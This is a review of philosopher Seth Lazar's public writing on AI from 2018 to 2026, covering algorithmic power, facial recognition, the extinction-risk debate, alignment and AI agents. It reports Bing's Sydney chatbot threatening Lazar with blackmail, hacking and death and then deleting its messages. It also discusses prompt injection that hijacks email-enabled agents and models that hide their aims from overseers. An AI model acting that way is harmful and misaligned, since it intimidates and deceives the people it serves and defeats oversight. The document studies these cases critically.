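# Seth Lazar's public writing and commentary on AI, 2018 to 2026

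## Lazar's background and his first articles on AI, 2018 to 2022

Seth Lazar is a moral and political philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for both general readers and academics. He came to the subject from the ethics of war. His Oxford doctorate, finished in 2009, was about war and the special duties people have to those close to them, and in *Sparing Civilians* (2016) he defended the principle that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. Much of his other early work was about self-defence and how to act rightly when the outcome is uncertain. By 2011 he had moved to the Australian National University (ANU), where he headed the School of Philosophy from 2017 to 2019, according to the CV published by his research group, the MINT Lab.

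In 2019 Lazar became founding lead of Humanising Machine Intelligence, an ANU project with AUD 5.5 million in funding that brought together philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists. The ANU School of Philosophy announced a public launch that August, with a lecture by Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who had warned that automation could erode people's moral skill. Lazar later left the post for a research fellowship, and in 2022 he launched the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab ("normative" means concerned with what people ought to do). He moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2025.

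The AI in Lazar's early articles was mostly machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to classify or predict, for example to match faces or price insurance. Since late 2022, public debate has centred on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text. A language model agent is a system in which such a model plans and uses software tools to act. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Some researchers fear rogue AI, which would pursue harmful aims on its own, against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The gravest danger they discuss is extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans.

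Alignment means making an AI system behave as it should, and people disagree about whether the standard should be the user's wishes, the developer's rules or moral reasons. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company, Lazar warned that agents aligned only to their users' interests would disregard everyone else. In his approach, sociotechnical AI safety, he looks for AI's dangers in the people and institutions around a system as well as in the system itself.

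### Three questions about power

Lazar often writes about power in his public work. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) starts from a standard definition, on which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can do this by affecting his prospects directly, changing his options, or influencing what he believes and wants. Software gives its owners all three means. A government can use an algorithm to allocate visas, a publisher can make a digital file impossible to copy, and a search company can shape what people learn about an election. Lazar measures such power by its degree (how strongly it affects a person), its scope (how much of that person's life it affects) and its concentration (how many people the same holder has power over).

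He asks what any such power is used for, how it is used and who holds it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) borrows this scheme and illustrates it with a bail hearing. The "who" question is why Magistrate Smith, rather than Joe, may decide on a defendant's bail. The "how" question covers such things as notice, consistency and a chance to contest the decision, and the "what" question concerns the ends that the magistrate may pursue.

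Legitimacy is what makes power rightful, and Lazar holds that good results alone cannot supply it. He uses the term a little more narrowly in his academic work. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he pairs "procedural legitimacy", which concerns how people use power, with "proper authority", which concerns who may use it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he traces procedural legitimacy to the demand that the governed be able to hold their rulers to strict rules, check that they comply, and challenge them when they overstep.

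Bail also shows why he thinks the "what" question is not enough. Some US courts consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and Northpointe, the company behind it, keeps its workings secret. A much better program could predict accurately, spread its errors equally across racial groups, and help courts jail fewer people with no rise in crime. But even with good aims and good results, a defendant still could not find out how his score arose, so he would have little to say against it. The program would also apply a definition of fairness that its engineers built in and no legislature chose. Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive could tell its engineers to switch to a different definition and so affect decisions across dozens of jurisdictions, which no individual could once do without going through legislatures and courts.

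Lazar argues that it matters who wrote the formula, even to a defendant it keeps out of jail. He appeals to individual liberty, people's standing as moral equals, and a community's right to govern itself, all of which can be at the mercy of even a benevolent vendor. He therefore adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. This is persuasive about courts, which nobody can opt out of, but less obviously so about services that people can leave. It also leaves the problem of what to do in the meantime. If switching off the better program would put people back in jail, it seems sensible to keep it running while a legislature debates it, opens it to inspection and creates a right of appeal.

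### Driverless cars and moral skill, 2018 and 2019

His first article on AI for a general audience already contained much of this. In October 2018 researchers published the results of the Moral Machine experiment, which used a website to show visitors imaginary crashes and ask whom a driverless car should spare. It collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Lazar and his co-author mistook the number of decisions for the number of people. Respondents preferred to save the young over the old and more people over fewer, but also executives over the homeless. In *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, published in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, Lazar and Klein (2018) argued that such surveys can play only a limited part in deciding what the cars should do.

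One reason is that quick clicks capture people's first judgements, but ethical AI should reflect their best ones. The researchers had left out race and nationality as grounds for choice, so they already accepted that some preferences should not count.

Another, more technical reason is that the website offered certain outcomes, while real cars act under uncertainty. Suppose a car must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, the car should risk killing the child only if the child's death counts as less than five times as bad as the pensioner's, because the risk to the pensioner is five times as high. The survey showed that people tend to rank the child's death as worse, but it did not measure by how much, and an engineer cannot settle the case without that figure.

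Lazar and Klein's last argument was political. They held that citizens should handle moral disagreement through democratic participation, by debating and justifying their choices to one another. Adding up preferences omits this justification. A human driver who defended her actions after a crash by citing a poll would sound absurd. Lazar took the same position when his ANU project began, saying in the statement ANU published that the values people build into AI "should be democratically legitimate".

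Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team later gave a fairly modest defence of their work in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*. They grant that surveys raise many concerns but maintain that they help to identify what citizens expect of machines, and they report that the public, experts and citizens of different countries want different things. This does not conflict with Lazar and Klein, who had praised the team for its caution. But Lazar and Klein's article does not explain which body should hold the debate, or what a manufacturer should do until it reaches a conclusion.

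In 2019 Lazar and Claire Benn, a philosopher on the ANU project, discussed whether people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them. They spoke with Rashna Farrukh of the Philosopher's Zone, a radio programme on Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, Humanising Machine Intelligence's plan for a research project that the two led, gives the full argument. If moral judgement is a practical skill, people need practice to acquire it. People also tend to defer to automated systems, which seldom give reasons. If a high court used a machine to issue verdicts without reasons, lawyers would learn to predict rulings and stop thinking about what justifies them. The loss of skill would matter most when the machine failed, because humans who had never practised on easy cases would then have to decide the hard ones.

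The plan acknowledged that no long-term study yet existed, and it proposed laboratory tests, such as checking whether people cheat more after a machine has made moral decisions for them. It also suggested that a robot that did the shopping and cooking could leave parents more time for their children, and that designers could keep people in practice by having a system pass them a random sample of decisions.

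Lazar also appeared that year in two episodes of Hi-Phi Nation, a philosophy podcast, and his CV lists them at "approx. 100,000 downloads". The figure is plausible, since a year after the show began its host reported 60,000 downloads for the first episode and about 20,000 subscribers. The downloads reflect the podcast's audience more than any following of Lazar's own.

### Surveillance and the pandemic, 2020

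Lazar published three articles on surveillance in 2020. His *We're Sleepwalking Into a World of Mass Surveillance* appeared in Barron's, an American financial magazine. In July, he and two colleagues returned to the sleepwalking metaphor to answer the claim that anyone with a smartphone has already surrendered their privacy. They argued that having sleepwalked into a surveillance society is no reason to refuse to wake up.

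Lazar and the epidemiologist Meru Sheel wrote about the phone apps that governments wanted for tracing the contacts of people with COVID-19. They called the apps vital tools and asked, in their title, "who decides how they work?" Apple and Google, which controlled the software on nearly every smartphone, offered governments a way to build such apps, but only if the apps matched contacts on people's phones rather than in a central database. Australia's app, COVIDSafe, relied on a central database. The companies' design may well have been better for privacy, but it settled a trade-off between privacy and public health that voters had never entrusted to them. Elected governments had a stronger claim to decide, though they did not necessarily have the public's trust. Another article in The Conversation suggested that citizens may fear tracking by the authorities more than tracking by Google and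 Apple.

### Facial recognition

The most forceful of the early pieces was *Large-scale facial recognition is incompatible with a free society* (July 2020), in which Lazar, Benn and Günther called for a moratorium on face surveillance in Australia. Privacy.org.au, a privacy campaigners' site, and Stuff, a South African site, republished it.

The three authors did not object to every use of facial recognition. Unlocking a phone with it is convenient, and searching recorded footage for a suspect can help the police. The software can compare a face with one file, as a passport gate does, or with a list of wanted people, or it can match every image to a database of the whole population. It can work after the event or in real time, and on separate or combined datasets. The authors used "face surveillance" to mean the far end of these scales, where the state tracks many people live across linked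 cameras.

They made three main arguments against facial recognition in The Conversation. First, the software makes more false matches for black faces, especially those of black women, and since a match usually leads to something unwelcome, such as an arrest, minorities suffer more from its errors. Second, even when the software works, it lets a government predict and control what people do, and people are less free simply because the government has that power. Third, people have a right to control their own biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the geometry of a face), and cameras that extract it without consent violate that right.

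The argument from errors has weakened the most over time, and a case that rested on biased errors would now be weak. By January 2024, the libertarian magazine Reason (2024) reported that differences in accuracy by race, gender and age had become statistically insignificant, and that Clearview AI, a company that had scraped billions of faces from the web, ranked among the most accurate in US government tests. But a good laboratory score does not guarantee good results on a dark street, and even a very accurate system produces many false alarms when it scans a crowd. If it wrongly flags one face in a thousand, scanning a million passers-by will flag about a thousand innocent people, even if few wanted people are in the crowd.

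Accuracy doesn't answer the argument from freedom. If anything, it strengthens the argument, because a system that never loses anyone gives its owner more control. But the argument sets too high a standard. The authors wrote that freedom is about making it "impossible" for others to interfere with you, and no state with a police force can meet that test. The idea comes from the republican tradition, whose philosophers usually require only that nobody can interfere at will, without checks by law and by the people affected. Lazar knew this tradition well, having taught a seminar on liberty with Philip Pettit, its leading modern exponent. On that reading, the argument counts against unchecked surveillance but leaves room for the checked kind. In the 2022 paper on explanation, Lazar used a different idea of liberty, as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, though he expected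 his conclusions to hold on most reasonable definitions. Good law can protect liberty in this sense by lowering the risk of wrongful interference.

That leaves the right to biometric data, which the article asserts more than it defends. The authors accept that a good enough cause can override this right where necessary, but say the benefit of scanning on any one occasion is too unlikely to qualify. Yet they also accept searches of recorded footage, which take biometric data from bystanders too. The difference must then be how specific the need is and how likely the search is to succeed. Some live searches would also meet a specific need and have a good chance of success, such as a search for an abducted child who was recorded on camera in a particular district twenty minutes earlier.

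A defender of regulated use can build on that concession by proposing a scheme with strict limits. Parliament would list the crimes and emergencies that qualify, a judge would approve a short watchlist for one place and time, the software would delete every face that does not match, and an outside body would audit the results and publish them. This would address each of Lazar's three questions. Supporters can add that restraint by a few firms achieves little. When Meta, Amazon and Microsoft cut back their facial recognition services, less scrupulous companies took a larger share of the market, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022). That is a reason to legislate, but a legal moratorium would also bind those companies.

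The best reply is that cameras and software outlast the government that promised to limit them. Edward Santow, Australia's outgoing human rights commissioner, complained in 2021 that governments invoke terrorism to pass broad laws and then use them for other purposes, Crikey reported. According to Reason, the activist Anna Kuznetsova tested the system in Moscow, which has over 200,000 surveillance cameras, by sending photographs of herself to a black-market data seller. These are strong grounds for a moratorium where the rules are missing or weak, but they do not prove the claim in the article's title that no free society could use the technology on a large scale under any rules.

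Legislators have mostly regulated facial recognition rather than banning it. A year after the article, the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended a temporary ban on high-risk uses, including by police, but Australia adopted no general moratorium. Lazar and his ANU colleagues had made a submission to the commission's inquiry, though there is no evidence that they influenced it. A 2023 law largely confines the federal government's face-matching services to one-to-one checks, and the Privacy Act covers how businesses handle biometric data. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in part because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court did not rule out the technology, and police forces have since expanded its use.

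The European Union's rules, in force since February 2025, come closest to what the article called for. The EU's AI Act bars police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, except to find particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in urgent cases approval can come just after the search begins. The act also bans the indiscriminate scraping of faces on which Clearview built its business. Campaigners still object to the technology. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (October 2025) argued that it adds little to security and violates fundamental rights.

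## The 2023 dispute over extinction risk

### Threats from a chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft gave selected users a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. In some conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney, its internal code name, and became hostile or amorous. On 16 February Lazar posted a screen recording on Twitter in which the chatbot wrote to him "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", claimed it could expose and ruin him, and then deleted its messages. In a second post that day he said it had threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist it had urged to leave his wife.

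TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* named Lazar and quoted the blackmail threat, and My Modern Met, an arts and culture site, reproduced both of his posts. In *Gaslighting, love bombing and narcissism* (2023), the computer scientist Toby Walsh mentioned a threat to kill an ANU professor, without naming the professor. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists Lazar among those harmed in *Incident 503*. The entry also links to coverage in the Washington Post, The Register and elsewhere, some of which may not mention him.

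Lazar wrote in his first post that ChatGPT's real achievement had been to avoid scandals like this one, and that he hoped Bing would manage the same. A week later he lectured at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. In the handout, *Ethics for Generative Agents*, which he later revised, he reported that Sydney had also invited him to join a kidnapping plot and had pleaded that he, Roose and the chatbot could be "a team, a family, a love triangle". He thought critics who called such systems "glorified autocomplete" were underrating them, though he did not believe the machine was becoming conscious. Developers train chatbots to pursue particular goals in conversation, he argued, and a simulated agent can manipulate people as well as a real one. He expected people to become very attached to AI companions. If a private company hosts the companion, he wrote, it is as though your best friend were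 a hostage. The company can raise the price or change the terms, and a new owner could instruct the companion to nudge its users' politics.

The exchange also contributed to an essay in the New York Times that June on what gives humans moral worth, according to MINT Lab's *Machines and Morality in the New York Times*. The same year, Lazar gave interviews to the podcasts Science Vs, for an episode on whether AI was out of control, and Philosophy Bites, on political philosophy in the age of AI.

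The Oxford handout also contains an early version of his position on extinction. Lazar said he was agnostic about whether AGI would arrive and what it would do, and asked what people could usefully do without knowing. He called appeals to extinction "moral inflation", arguing that the stakes either outweigh every other consideration or give no guidance because any given action seems as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it. He thought the dispute mattered little in practice, since the measures that reduce other AI risks would also reduce this one.

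### The extinction essay and the reply

The dispute became hard to avoid in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for preventing extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the subject reached the White House and 10 Downing Street that year, and how the journal Nature objected in an editorial that AI already posed risks.

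Lazar published his answer on 30 May with Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent advances might have made extinction more likely, but denied that preventing it was a global priority, a label they reserved for problems that are both the most important and the most urgent. A technologist who had taken a sabbatical to study the risk soon posted a point-by-point response, *Yes, avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers.

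The essay first argues that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely than a rogue AI to cause the harms feared from one, and would do so much sooner. The Alignment Forum reply was that the signatories worried about malicious people as well. This is correct on the wording of the statement, because "extinction from AI" covers both routes. The forecast that misuse will come first is plausible, since an AI that could do great harm by itself could probably do it earlier under someone's direction. Experts' worries fit this loosely. In a survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came top, but only 26.8% chose them. Even if misuse does come first, the defences against it may not work against a rogue system. Police can deter or arrest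 a criminal, and a company can watch what its model does for him, but neither helps much when the model itself is hiding what it does.

The essay's next argument, about power, was the closest to Lazar's earlier work. He and his co-authors wrote that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used their control of it to gain wealth and power. They argued that the executives who signed the statement were in the best position to do that, and that the rules these executives proposed for future rogue AI would entrench them further. They compared the executives to Prometheus, who brought people fire in Greek myth, and warned against letting those who profit from the fire also serve as "the firefighters".

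The reply defended the signatories' motives. Hinton had given up a lucrative job at Google to speak freely, and the leading academics were calling for curbs on their own life's work. Shane Legg had written about the danger in his doctoral thesis, long before he co-founded DeepMind. A chief executive would also have little commercial reason to announce that his product might kill everyone. These points show that many of the signatories were sincere, but the essay's charge against the executives doesn't depend on bad faith. A licensing scheme that only rich companies can afford would shut out their competitors even if everyone who proposed it were sincere. Whether a given rule has that effect depends on details such as whether it applies to every developer or only to the few that train the largest models, and the essay did not examine any particular proposal.

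Lazar and his co-authors then argued that if the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. The Alignment Forum reply described this as a coordination problem like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. A careful company that shut down alone would hand the lead to a careless one, so the remedy had to be international, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

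That clears the companies of inconsistency, because a person can believe a race is deadly and still think that dropping out alone would make it worse. It is a weaker defence of what they went on to do, because the heads of the three leading companies had all signed the same statement, and a joint halt by those three would have been a far bigger step than one company's withdrawal. The essay had also called for a handover to governments, which goes further than stopping.

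The essay supposed that most signatories would instead say that runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance that nobody could predict. In that case, it argued, the harms that AI was already doing should come first. The essay expected AI to worsen inequality, and expected power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies to use it in ways that undermined freedom. It argued that people could start reducing these risks immediately, and that a society that neglected them could hardly expect to handle worse ones later.

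One of the reply's two answers to this was that work on a very hard problem is urgent even if the danger is decades away, because a solution may take as long to find. It cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected AGI within ten years, and Hinton, who said within twenty. Lazar's counter-argument, in the Oxford handout, is that if dangerous abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably, there is no reason to expect technical fixes for today's models to work on the models that have them. The disagreement therefore depends on how closely future systems will resemble present ones, as well as on when they arrive. The essay's dilemma also leaves out a view many people held, that the danger was not immediate but might arrive within a decade or two through steady improvement, without a breakthrough. Under the newsletter version of the essay, one reader objected that developers were already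 turning language models into the controllers of agents.

The other answer was that extinction is permanent, while societies can recover from inequality or concentrated power, which makes those harms "categorically less important". Extinction is certainly permanent, but the conclusion is too strong. A dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone and crush all opposition might never end either, and the usual definition of existential risk, which Lazar gives in his handout, includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The permanence of extinction also doesn't show which efforts would reduce the risk. A research programme that would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% would be worth more than almost anything else a government could buy, but the size of the stakes is no reason to fund a programme if nobody can tell whether it would raise or lower that chance.

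The essay's last major point went unanswered. The essay argued that the future of AI is within people's collective control, and that consulting the public on rules for "god-like AI" is not enough. It called for asking whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems built at all. People who fear extinction have good reason to welcome the question, since a public that said no would give them much of what they want. But the essay did not specify who should ask it, or what one country's refusal would achieve if another went ahead. Lazar returned to the subject in a later essay on democracy and AGI.

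### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the statement complained more simply that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is doing now. Lazar and his co-authors came close to this when they wrote that extreme risks should not dominate the conversation and that people who had long warned of other dangers had received less attention.

The best test of the claim so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate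 harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe raised fears of catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first experiment they raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its participants rated immediate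 harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about anything else. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because five headlines are far less exposure. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, goes further than the data allow in taking the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

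Governments and funders also have limited attention, which an experiment on individuals cannot measure. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes their attention from that of individuals and treats the effect on agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. Nobody knows how these grants and agendas would have differed without the talk of extinction.

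*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' claim that warnings of extinction feed hype and investment, because ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the warnings. It accepts that talk of extinction could distract when it is very abstract and openly plays down current harms, and that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves might have the same effect.

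None of this tests the essay's main worry, which was about concentrated power. The public could care as much as ever about bias while a handful of companies wrote the rules for everyone else. To test that, researchers would have to establish who drafted the rules, what compliance cost small and large developers, and whether the leading companies' market share grew afterwards. The survey of 272 experts does show that the worry is common, with 23.5% putting the centralisation of power among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

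### Sociotechnical safety

That July, Lazar proposed an alternative in a *Science* editorial written with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products, and that Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models. They feared that a narrow technical agenda would set the priorities for this spending, and argued that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

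To prevent email fraud, a purely technical project might train a model to refuse to write fraudulent messages. Researchers taking a sociotechnical approach would also study how banks check unusual transfers, who profits from lax checks, and whether the victims had any say in what counted as safe enough. This approach suits extinction risk as well as everyday harm, because a laboratory's decision to release a dangerous model depends on its incentives and on who can overrule it. The word "only" is harder to defend, because if a model has hidden aims, someone still has to find a way to detect them, and institutional reform will not do that. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) is more open, arguing that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether it deals with bias or with the alignment of advanced systems.

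Lazar tried to bring the two camps together. In November 2023 he co-organised a two-day workshop at Stanford for AI safety researchers and researchers who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, a co-host, participants noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. The editorial had readers on both sides. Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies technology's social effects, put it first in a list of ten readings in *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, including Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, who are both known for work on alignment, also cited it in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025).

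That November Lazar also wrote in the Guardian about a draft memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget on the government's own use of AI. According to CAIDP's *OMB Request for Comment* (2023), the draft would have required federal agencies to adopt safeguards wherever they used AI that affected people's rights or safety. In *Guardian Op-Ed* (2024), a note on his lab's website, Lazar called the memo "excellent" and the newspaper's headline misleading. The memo is a good example of what he had in mind, since it regulates how officials use a system and doesn't cover how the model is trained.

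### What alignment can and cannot do

Lazar wrote his most detailed 2023 article on safety with Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, for the newsletter those two run. It was about "model alignment", the attempt to prevent harm by changing the model, and chiefly about reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgements to train the model towards the kind of answer those people prefer. Researchers had shown that users could get around this training, and some commentators concluded that AI development should pause.

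Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, replied that the critics expected the wrong thing from RLHF. RLHF had largely stopped chatbots from insulting people unprovoked. Before that, a prompt as short as "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to draw bigotry from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and no company could sell such a model to the public. In the Oxford handout, Lazar had pointed out the drawback with a comparison from the ethics of war. A weapon that complies better with the laws of war may kill more innocent people because armies feel freer to use it, and a politer chatbot can likewise do more harm because more people use it.

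The three argued that model alignment is "pointless" against determined attackers. A government can train its own model, and a fraudster with a small budget can pay someone to train the restraints out of an open model, one whose files anyone can download. Research suggested that this was possible even with closed models. They concluded that society should assume unaligned models exist and protect what attackers will target, for instance by fixing software flaws before criminals find them.

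Most people who misuse a chatbot are less determined than that. A teenager who wants to bully a classmate will use whatever product is available, and its maker can scan for known tricks, read the logs and ban offenders. Alignment is one of several useful barriers against such misuse. Microsoft, for example, restricted Sydney without changing the model. The day after Lazar's posts, it limited users to five questions per session because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long conversations.

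"Pointless" is too strong, because some attackers want abilities that only the newest closed models have, and a refusal can delay them, add to their expenses and make them more likely to get caught. A follow-up in the same newsletter, *AI safety is not a model property*, was more careful. It accepted that developers should train models to refuse some requests whatever the user's purpose, such as requests for sexual images of children, and said that safety had to cover much more than the model.

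The article discusses rogue AI in a footnote, which repeats the extinction essay's argument that people using AI will be dangerous before AI itself is. Since alignment cannot stop those people, the footnote concludes, it is "moot" whether alignment could stop a rogue system. This doesn't follow, because a method that cannot restrain a hostile government might still keep a company's own model from acting against it. Better-protected software would help against both threats, but less so against a model that already has its owner's passwords. The three authors partly anticipated this problem. They warned that an attacker could hijack a chatbot with access to someone's email by sending that person a malicious message, and that alignment would matter more as AI systems gained autonomy.

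## Essays on AI agents and democracy, 2024 and 2025

At the start of 2024 Lazar turned from the dispute over extinction to the next five to ten years, when he expected language model agents, which he then called "generative agents", to change everyday life. In *Frontier AI ethics*, which the online magazine Aeon published that February, he accepted much of the case against existing language models. He agreed that they turn the creative work of millions of people into private profit, depend on questionable labour practices, reinforce stereotypes and do considerable environmental damage. But he argued that critics who see them only as the latest form of exploitative digital capitalism overlook what the technology can newly do. He thought people who focus only on extinction overlook it too, because their more outlandish scenarios require a scientific advance that had not yet happened.

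Lazar didn't rule out an AI catastrophe during this period. He thought the next models might power agents that attack computer networks on their own, which would be disastrous even without a rogue AI. In March he suggested on Generally Intelligent, a podcast made by Imbue, that extinction attracts attention partly because everyone agrees it would be bad, which spares people harder questions about what they want from AI. That may explain some of the interest, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, he later defended making forecasts like the one about network attacks.

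### Moral concepts and moral behaviour

The agents in the Aeon essay can use other software, such as a calculator for a sum they are likely to get wrong. Developers train the underlying model to predict the next word, then give it examples of helpful answers, and then apply RLHF, which relies on people's comparisons of its answers. In a variant, reinforcement learning with AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model compares the answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic, which invented the method, calls its list a constitution.

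Lazar was impressed by the results when he asked ChatGPT to imagine being an assistance robot watching a woman leave a supermarket with several bags while reaching for a small child's hand. Its answer included the risk that she might drop the shopping while holding the child's hand, and the need to strap the child in. It favoured carrying the bags over taking the child's hand, which might make mother and child anxious, and allowed for the woman refusing help. Earlier AI systems could not work with moral concepts like these. An agent that can use them may be able to get a job done at a reasonable cost and ask if unsure, as people routinely instruct human assistants to do.

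Lazar also found gaps in the methods. Claude, Anthropic's model, learned its principles one at a time, and nobody explicitly trained it to weigh them against each other. If a novelist asks how a character could poison someone, an accident of training may determine whether Claude answers to be helpful or refuses out of caution. Because such choices control what millions of users can do, Lazar regarded them as a form of government that nobody had justified.

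RLHF leaves another gap when a model begins to act. It suits text because raters judge what developers want to improve. But an agent may also send a payment or delete a file, and raters who approve of its writing have not evaluated those actions.

By Lazar's own account, moral behaviour requires concepts, a sensible way to organise them, the motivation to act on them, and enough self-control to do so. The supermarket test bears mainly on the concepts, and someone can understand a concept very well without behaving morally, as a good con artist understands trust.

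### Companions, attention guardians and universal intermediaries

Lazar made three forecasts in the essay, ordered by how soon he expected each kind of agent to become widespread. The first was about AI companions, and he repeated his Oxford warning about companies that own people's artificial friends. He also asked whether people who take their late-night worries to a machine would have more patience for their friends, or whether those friendships would lose something that made them close.

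Lazar believed that a simulated friend is worth less than a real one, though he admitted that he had no full theory of why. He also wrote that agents have no mind because their models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This inference is hasty because, as he pointed out himself, models trained only to predict text can also learn to translate and play chess, so we can't tell what a system is capable of from its training task alone.

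Lazar's second forecast was "attention guardians," AI agents that would read social media posts on a user's behalf and filter them by her stated wishes. A social media company's recommendation system instead collects data on what millions of people click and infers what each of them wants. Someone who clicks on every angry political video will therefore get more of them, even if she wishes she watched fewer. An attention guardian could ask her what she wanted, and it would not need data on other users. Lazar expected the big platforms to block such agents, so he placed more hope in open networks such as Mastodon.

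His third forecast was the "universal intermediary", an agent that stands between a person and all their digital services and carries out spoken or written requests. The obstacle was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads. If the agent had to ask permission before every action, it would be safer but save its user much less work.

The philosopher Brian Leiter recommended the essay on his widely read blog, Leiter Reports, in *"Frontiers" of AI ethics* (2024). He wrote that Lazar "clearly knows a lot about AI", unlike many who write about the subject. RealClearBooks picked up the essay the next day in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024). Lazar also released a scholarly version, *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), that April.

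By late 2026 people could buy something close to the universal intermediary. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects, and can do so without being prompted. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

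Lazar had expected this kind of agent to spread last, yet it reached the mass market in under three years. The companies may not have solved prompt injection, but may have decided that customers will accept the risk. The hopeful half of his forecast, in which people run such agents themselves, fits these products less well. Muse could also work as an attention guardian, but Meta depends on advertising revenue and has little reason to offer an agent that hides ads.

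### Platform agents and agent advocates

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Lazar and Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, predicted that the first successful agents would be "platform agents", which dominant internet companies, or companies trying to replace them, control and run in their own interests. They proposed building "agent advocates" instead. The user controls an agent advocate, which acts only for that user and runs on the user's own device or a private encrypted server.

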